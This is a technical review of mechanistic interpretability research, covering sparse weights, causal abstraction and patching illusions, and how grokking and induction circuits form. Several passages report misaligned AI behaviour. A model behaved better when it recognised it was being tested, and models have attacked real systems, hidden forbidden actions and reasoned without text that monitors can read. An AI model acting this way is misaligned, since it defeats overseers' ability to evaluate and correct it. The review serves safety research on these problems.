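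The answer matters because explanations of single prompts can be combined into an explanation of the model only if the pieces they identify still work together. If one set of pieces explains a prompt about a princess and another explains a prompt about brackets, a model with both sets switched on should still give the right output for each.

VPD also has trouble with mechanisms that are needed on nearly every token, because it separates mechanisms by when the model needs them. The importance function is itself a transformer that nobody has explained. It takes in activations from all layers at once, and its scores show that a piece matters at a token but not why. The 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and Goodfire expects that larger models will require further changes to the method.

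### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

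They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer, while fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss on code.

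One circuit with only nine connections determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces one signal that is positive on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key to attend to the opening mark, and the second as its value to copy the type of mark to the end of the string.

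Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This explanation predicted an error that nobody had noticed, which explanations of circuits rarely do. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. It did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

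These circuits are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three simple-looking circuits to interpret in detail, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several neurons. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model that performs equally well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its performance and interpretability, but the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the interpretability. They don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

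The value of the approach therefore depends largely on whether ordinary models contain similar circuits. The shared mistake on long lists is encouraging, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. More direct evidence comes from *bridges*, small trained maps that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The sparse models in these experiments were trained to match the ordinary one, so the results don't show that separately trained models arrive at the same circuits.

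*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The fraction was far smaller in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model about the size of the one that VPD decomposed.

The circuits themselves are also in doubt. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The genuine task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

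In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with a pronoun referring to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person also works. Many of the circuits relied on this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone.

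Drori's search set the removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori blames the search, not sparse training. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests that the cause is cancellation, because a search with enough parts to choose from can remove a set whose effects offset one another so that the answer is still right. The proposed remedy is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets, as VPD does. Nobody knows yet whether the 16-fold difference in circuit size would remain if circuits were tested this way.

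## Why a tested explanation can still be wrong

Drori's circuit for a nonsense task shows that matching outputs are weak evidence for an explanation. A *causal test* also checks the steps between input and output. Researchers change one step in the explanation, make the corresponding change inside the network, and see whether both give the same result. This rules out many wrong explanations, but some still pass.

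### Matching an algorithm to a network

The formal version of this idea is *causal abstraction*. Researchers write the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables and propose a mapping from each variable to the activations that hold it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same output as changing the matching activations in the network.

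One test case in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is a small network that receives four items, split into a left pair and a right pair. It should answer "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L), then whether the right pair matches (R), and then checks whether L and R agree.

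To test this, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a predicted result. They run the algorithm on one input, the base, but give L the value it has for a second input, the source. The algorithm's output is the prediction for the network's output.

| | Items | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Source | D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
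| Base with L from the source | – | no | no | yes |

This is an informative prediction because neither input gives "yes" on its own.

Suppose the network has two hidden numbers and represents "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. It stores L along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and R along (−0.8, 0.6), and answers "yes" when the two readings have the same sign. The hidden vector is (1.4, 0.2) for the base and (−1.4, −0.2) for the source. Replacing only the base's part along L's direction with the source's gives (0.2, −1.4). Both readings are −1, so the network answers "yes", as predicted. If a researcher had assumed that the first hidden number was L and copied only that number from the source, the vector would be (−1.4, 0.2). The readings would be −0.68 and 1.24, and the network would wrongly answer "no".

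*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer. Researchers often use *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find a direction to test. DAS rotates the hidden vector, exchanges some of the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. It can therefore select a direction that produces the predicted answers even if the network does not normally use that direction.

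*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. *Constructive* abstraction, a stricter version, therefore requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

### Two parts that do the same job

Ablation can make an important part look useless. Suppose parts A and B each output 1, and the next layer computes min(1, A + B). Setting either part's output to 0 leaves the result at 1, but setting both to 0 changes the result to 0.

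| Removed | A + B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes the two parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the output depends on them completely. With the cancelling pieces in the previous section, removing both at once caused the error. Because neither kind of removal is enough alone, VPD tests removals in any combination.

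Language models have a related problem called backup behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes work by McGrath and colleagues in which ablating one component of a large model activated later components that are normally dormant. In the example, B would equal 1 − A. While A is 1, B is 0, so the intact model's activations give no sign of B's role. When a researcher removes A, B rises to 1 and the output stays the same.

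Researchers can tell the two cases apart by removing A while holding B at its value from the intact run. If B is a backup, the output falls to 0, which reveals A's normal role. If both parts are always active, the output stays at 1. Gurnee and colleagues similarly held some amounts fixed in the J-space experiments so that later layers could not rebuild a concept.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce the opposite error, making an unused direction appear to play a role. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that returns its input. It turns the number x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third hidden number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

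Suppose a researcher patches activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second number | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third number | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

The last patch combines two useless directions, yet it has the same effect as patching the real signal. The two runs differ by 2 in the first number, and patching along the diagonal changes the second number by 1, half of that difference. This change activates a pathway that the network otherwise never uses.

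Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributed almost nothing, but the team still used DAS to search it for a direction that carries the position. They also searched the residual stream just after that MLP.

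The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the difference between the model's logits for the right name and the wrong name. On average, the two logits are equal at 100%, and the wrong name has the higher logit above 100%.

| Location | Patching everything there | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
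| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In an MLP, the disconnected part of a direction is the part that the output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that later layers barely use. If a patch is genuine, removing this part should make little difference. That was true in the residual stream, but in the MLP the removal eliminated most of the patch's effect. Patching the whole MLP had no useful effect either. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, which gives DAS many ways to find such illusions.

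Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For example, an early layer might write a feature along (0.71, 0.71) while the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The first coordinate is then disconnected, but the network uses the feature. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu and colleagues also defended DAS because its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

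The first argument is right in general but does not explain the GPT-2 result. In the two-coordinate example, patching only the second coordinate would work as well as patching the whole direction, but in GPT-2's MLP the effect fell by more than two-thirds. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their three-number network, because rotating the hidden numbers can swap the roles of the genuine and illusory directions. In a real model, that rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

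### One network, thousands of explanations

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on every test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit. One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7. Each additional neuron like this multiplies the number of possible interpretations of the circuit.

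This ambiguity comes partly from insisting on logic gates, since it would be more accurate to say that the neuron adds its inputs. But Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These algorithms give the same answers through different steps. If both inputs are 1, "at least one" is true in the first algorithm, while both intermediate values in the second are false. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

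The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so large models that perform many tasks may be less ambiguous. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Researchers have also proposed two different algorithms for small networks trained on modular addition, and the next section discusses both.

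### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a fairly simple mapping, but causal abstraction does not require simple mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
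- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition, that every input has its own activation, lets a sufficiently complicated mapping act as a lookup table. The mapping can identify the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Because the mapping itself computes the algorithm, the network doesn't have to.

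The proof doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but experiments suggest the problem extends to them. Flexible mappings reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy with untrained networks on the task with four items, and 100% with untrained Pythia language models on sentences about who gave what to whom. The mappings also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less accurately. As with dictionaries trained on a shuffled network, a high score means little until researchers know what an untrained network would score.

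Restricting the mapping makes the test harder to pass. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible mapping worked almost perfectly throughout training, but a linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. However, a linear mapping can find only variables that the network stores linearly, so the restriction assumes an answer to one of the questions under study. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction may exclude few variables. The circles for days and months fit this assumption, since a rotation can isolate the plane in which a circle lies.

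But linear mappings can find false variables too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a stretch and skew of two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They searched the language model Pythia-1b for an absurd rule, that sentences about men take singular verbs and sentences about women take plural ones, and found a "feature" for it. Patching this feature from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" made plural verbs more likely. The mapping had combined a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. They call the result a *parasite feature*, and prove that a linear mapping can create one whenever the two directions exist and separate the inputs clearly enough.

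Their second example, a variable for the carry in addition, would be much easier to believe. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Changing that carry to 0 should give 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible mapping found one. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They found the variable most clearly in layer 20, but Feucht and colleagues had located the model's addition in layer 18, so the intervention may just have added 10 to a finished sum or subtracted 10 from it. The same method could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which changing a real carry would not do.

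Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the small drop in accuracy does not rule out a real carry variable, because backup components could have compensated for its removal.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates for the XOR network to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different algorithm. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a simple mapping with 90% accuracy against a complicated one with 100%.

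Predictions about new inputs have been more useful. The flexible mappings in the Pythia experiments generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training, which showed that the mappings were partly memorised. A successful prediction can also support an explanation, as when OpenAI's bracket circuit revealed a previously unnoticed error on long lists. But new inputs can only distinguish between two explanations if the explanations predict different results for them.

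Successfully editing a fact in a language model shows that the edit can control the model's answer, but not where the model stores the fact. A common way to make such an edit is to add a rank-one matrix to the weights of an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues show that this can have nearly the same effect as patching one direction, so it can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier been able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

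Combining tests helps because different wrong explanations tend to fail different tests. The supposed carry variable passed the patching test but looked unnecessary when the researchers removed it. Comparing the effect of the GPT-2 MLP direction with that of the whole layer exposed another illusion. However, no set of tests has yet been shown to rule out all but one explanation, even for a network as small as the XOR network.

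Méloux and colleagues question whether a model's behavior must have exactly one correct explanation. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms and make identical predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a model, two explanations that work equally well may both be acceptable. If they want to know which computation the model performs, they need stricter tests that also justify what the explanation leaves out.

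### How complete an explanation needs to be

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain entire models. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives three main reasons. More capable models had made new questions testable, progress on ambitious reverse engineering had been disappointing, and most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complex environments. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

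The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. One such task is to find a hidden aim that other researchers trained into a model. In its work on sparse autoencoders, the team had learned more from practical tests, like the one on harmful prompts, than from lowering the reconstruction error.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the new approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full explanation of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

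The result was useful, but how to interpret the 8% figure depends on what the direction affects. Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn that a direction found with a linear probe for one property could happen to steer an unrelated output. If the direction for test awareness also affected the model's willingness to misbehave, subtracting it would change the rate for a reason other than test awareness. So even practical work can need the causal checks described above.

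Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing models at other levels of detail.

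The DeepMind post focuses on disappointing progress, while Lindsey emphasises urgency. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitoring its written text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to a particular action, and they can make progress on that without explaining the rest of the model.

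In favour of continuing the full programme, a commenter on the DeepMind post argues that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific objection. If researchers compare every method with simpler ones that don't look inside the model, the methods they keep will be those that score well on the task, whether or not they produce understanding.

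Some safety questions seem to require a nearly complete explanation. Researchers can show that a model is pursuing a hidden aim by finding one mechanism responsible for it, but to show that the model has no hidden aim, they must rule out mechanisms they have not found, including backups that stay inactive until something removes the main one. A partial explanation can't rule these out, and nobody has yet produced a complete explanation of a large model.

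Nanda and colleagues accept part of this case. They cannot rule out that more ambitious work will succeed with time, and they agree that some of the field should continue it. They mainly dispute how many people should do so. They expect intellectually satisfying problems to attract researchers anyway, so they think the next person to join the field should probably choose more practical work.

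## How circuits form during training

Nearly all the circuits in the earlier sections came from networks that had finished training. To watch a circuit form, researchers save copies of a network during training, called *checkpoints*, and look for the circuit in each one. They have to know what to look for, so the best evidence comes from a very small task whose finished circuit they understand almost completely.

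That task is addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

### Addition with waves

The trained network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much like the rotation algorithm proposed for sums in language models. In a smaller case, 3 + 5 modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around the circle. The angles for 3 and 5 add up to one full turn plus the angle for 1, so the answer is 1.

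Let w = 2π/7, a seventh of a full turn. The embedding turns each number n into the pair (cos wn, sin wn), its position on the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two positions using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 3 and 5, the positions are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), and the identities give (0.62, 0.78), the position of 1. The network still has to turn this position into a score for each candidate answer c. It multiplies the position by (cos wc, sin wc), entry by entry, and adds the results. By a third identity, this gives

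cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 7, which is when c is the right answer. The last step requires only fixed weights, because cos wc and sin wc don't depend on the input.

One circle gives a narrow win. The right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.62. The network can do better by using other *frequencies*, which means going round the circle two or three times while counting from 0 to 7:

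| Candidate answer | Once round | Twice round | Three times round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

All the waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. This matters much more modulo 113, because with any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

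The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with that sum improved the loss on unseen pairs, so most of what the sum leaves out seems to be noise. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions through which the MLP passes its sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

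### Memorising, building and clearing up

The network develops this algorithm during training. It soon gets every training pair right but fails on nearly all the others. Its accuracy on these unseen pairs rises to almost 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Power and colleagues discovered this delayed jump and called it *grokking*.

Accuracy changes very little during the delay. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished circuit to define two better measures of progress. *Restricted loss* is computed from only the parts of the logits that belong to the five frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network would do on those pairs from memory alone.

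| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore forms gradually, and mostly before the jump in accuracy. A gradual change can produce a sudden one. Suppose that for some unseen pair the circuit adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, while the memorised part adds 6 to the logit of a wrong one. If the first number rises steadily to 5 and the second falls steadily to 3, the network's answer stays wrong until the first number exceeds the second, then immediately becomes right. If this happens for most unseen pairs at around the same time, accuracy jumps.

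*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This is a serious limit, because nobody could have calculated restricted loss at epoch 1,400 without already knowing the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come, and they expected larger models to need measures that don't depend on the task.

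### The cost of a lookup table

The training loss is already close to zero when the circuit begins to form, so something else has to favour it. Nanda and colleagues suspected *weight decay*, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the weights. It amounts to minimising

L = prediction loss + ½α|θ|²

where |θ|² is the sum of all the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or some other such restraint, their networks did not grok.

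Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this suspicion into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with small weights. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its prediction loss by making its logits larger, but this takes larger weights, which increase the weight penalty. Shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one gives the same logits with a smaller penalty, so gradient descent keeps making that shift.

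Varma and colleagues argue that whether the circuit that generalises is more efficient than a lookup table depends on the number of training examples. A lookup table needs more weight for each new example, whereas a circuit that performs the addition handles new examples with the weights it already has. Suppose the adding circuit needs a squared weight of 1,000 to reach a certain logit, and the table needs 0.5 per example. With 1,000 examples, the table needs only 500 and is more efficient than the circuit, but with 4,000 it needs 2,000 and is less efficient. The two are equally efficient at 2,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*.

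The theory also requires the better circuit to be slower to learn, because otherwise generalisation would not be delayed. One simulation used two ready-made lookup tables, one correct on unseen examples and one wrong. Grokking appeared when the correct table was both more efficient and slower to learn. The network generalised immediately when both tables were equally fast to learn, and never generalised when the correct table was less efficient.

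Varma and colleagues then tested the theory's prediction about dataset size. They isolated memorising by giving training pairs random answers, so the networks could only memorise them. They isolated the adding circuit by training on large datasets and keeping only the networks in which the waves made up over 95% of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit and the adding networks did not, as the theory predicted.

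A more surprising prediction is that a network can forget how to add. Researchers trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on a small part of the same data. When this part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed to almost zero, which the researchers called *ungrokking*. Networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but these networks were retrained only on data they had already seen. The collapse occurred at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits.

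Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture, though the theory doesn't require this. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, somewhat above the estimated critical size, at least six stopped at intermediate accuracy, one at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues guess that each rise in accuracy came from a new circuit that was more efficient than the last but slower to learn, which would mean that training selects among many circuits rather than two.

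### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues found that networks can also grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their account incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker bias toward efficient circuits, which would fit the observation that grokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) surveys about a dozen other studies of grokking. Several of them also attribute it to weight decay, but some explanations don't require weight decay. For example, Kumar and colleagues (2024) obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. In their account, the network first fits the training data using the more or less random features it started with, then generalises once it has learned features that suit the task. How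 long this takes depends on how poorly the starting features suit the task.

Another study in the survey, by Xu and colleagues, suggests that the cleanup phase, in which a network clears out what it memorised, is not always necessary. They trained networks on data in which some labels were deliberately wrong. The networks memorised these labels early, and later became nearly optimal on new examples while still remembering the wrong labels.

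Leon concludes that nobody has a unified explanation, and that some of the competing explanations may describe the same process at different levels. That seems plausible for the accounts above, since a network can't move weight to an efficient circuit before it has learned the features the circuit uses. But the circuit efficiency account has the better record so far, because it predicted ungrokking before anyone had observed it.

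### A different way to add

Training does not always produce this adding circuit. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the algorithm described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Clock has to multiply one number's sines and cosines by the other's. Attention does this well because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues gave every token the same fixed weight. The network can then only add the two embeddings, which amounts to finding the midpoint between two positions on the circle.

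The midpoint turns out to be enough. On the circle of seven numbers, four pairs add up to 1. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is position 4 itself, on the edge of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the same direction, 0.62 of the way out from the centre. For 2 and 6 it is 0.22 of the way out, and for 0 and 1 it is 0.90, both in exactly the opposite direction. All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has a line of its own. The network only has to find the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. An absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The score for a candidate c is then approximately

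|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza formula multiplies the Clock's score by the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network should therefore have low confidence on those pairs, and the one Zhong and colleagues examined did. When they left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

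Gradually restoring normal attention also moved networks from one algorithm to the other. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks switched to the Clock only after more attention was restored. All of these networks had the same training data and reached perfect accuracy, so no one could have identified a network's algorithm from its task or score.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test of whether their embeddings form circles, as did about 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The rest placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work. Even on this task, then, the best-understood circuit in the field is one of several that training can produce.

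*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In a network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 is active at roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Its activity therefore approximates a remainder after dividing by four. Other groups of neurons give other approximate remainders, and together these single out one answer, as exact remainders do in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The similarity is real, but the two algorithms still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues found, because only a Pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers.

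### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Even with the algorithm fixed, the training method affects how many neurons carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons per layer on addition modulo 31. To count the neurons in use, they took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

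Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 4/2 = 2, and four equal ones give 4.

With ordinary Adam, the first layer ended up with about 154 effective neurons. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights, keeping its direction, so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. With this change, the layer had 254 effective neurons and the network used the same wave-based algorithm. Accuracy on unseen pairs was slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, rescaling increased the number of effective neurons from 332 to 2,046.

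In their explanation, weight decay shrinks every neuron a little at each step, while the gradient builds up the neurons that reduce the loss. A neuron gradually drops out if its gradient is too weak to offset this shrinking. This happens during the grokking delay. Nearly all the neurons were in use when the network had just fitted its training pairs, but around 60% were in use by the time it generalised.

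Networks with spread-out circuits worked better after random deletion of neurons, while those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using neurons that had dropped out. If researchers find that a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, that number may reflect the optimiser as well as the difficulty of the task. Seven of the eight alternative optimisers that Sager and colleagues tried also gave concentrated circuits, so the networks that people usually study may all tend to have them.

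### The sudden arrival of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in language models within a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. These heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump. Models with a single layer never went through this change.

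An induction head needs an earlier head to mark each position with the token before it, and those marks are useless until an induction head reads them. This mutual dependence may be enough to explain why the circuit forms suddenly. Let p be the strength of the earlier head and q that of the later one, and suppose the loss falls in proportion to p × q. The gradient for p is then proportional to q, and the gradient for q to p. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially and take about 4.6 units of time to reach 1. Halfway through, the circuit has only 1% of its final strength, so the loss has barely fallen. If p is 1 from the beginning, q needs only about one unit of time. In their simulation, Varma and colleagues also wrote the better circuit's strength as a product of two numbers to make it form slowly.

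In an experiment close to this second case, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the key at each position could include part of the previous position's key, which replaces the earlier head's function. Induction heads then appeared sooner in two-layer models and also appeared in one-layer models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues fixed selected activations throughout training and identified three parts of the circuit whose interaction produces the jump.

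A circuit may not last after it forms. Varma and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues, who found that, without weight decay, answers stored in the weights later replaced in-context learning from induction heads. With weight decay, in-context learning remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that efficiency also explains this result, since copying from the text is a general method and a store of answers grows with the data.

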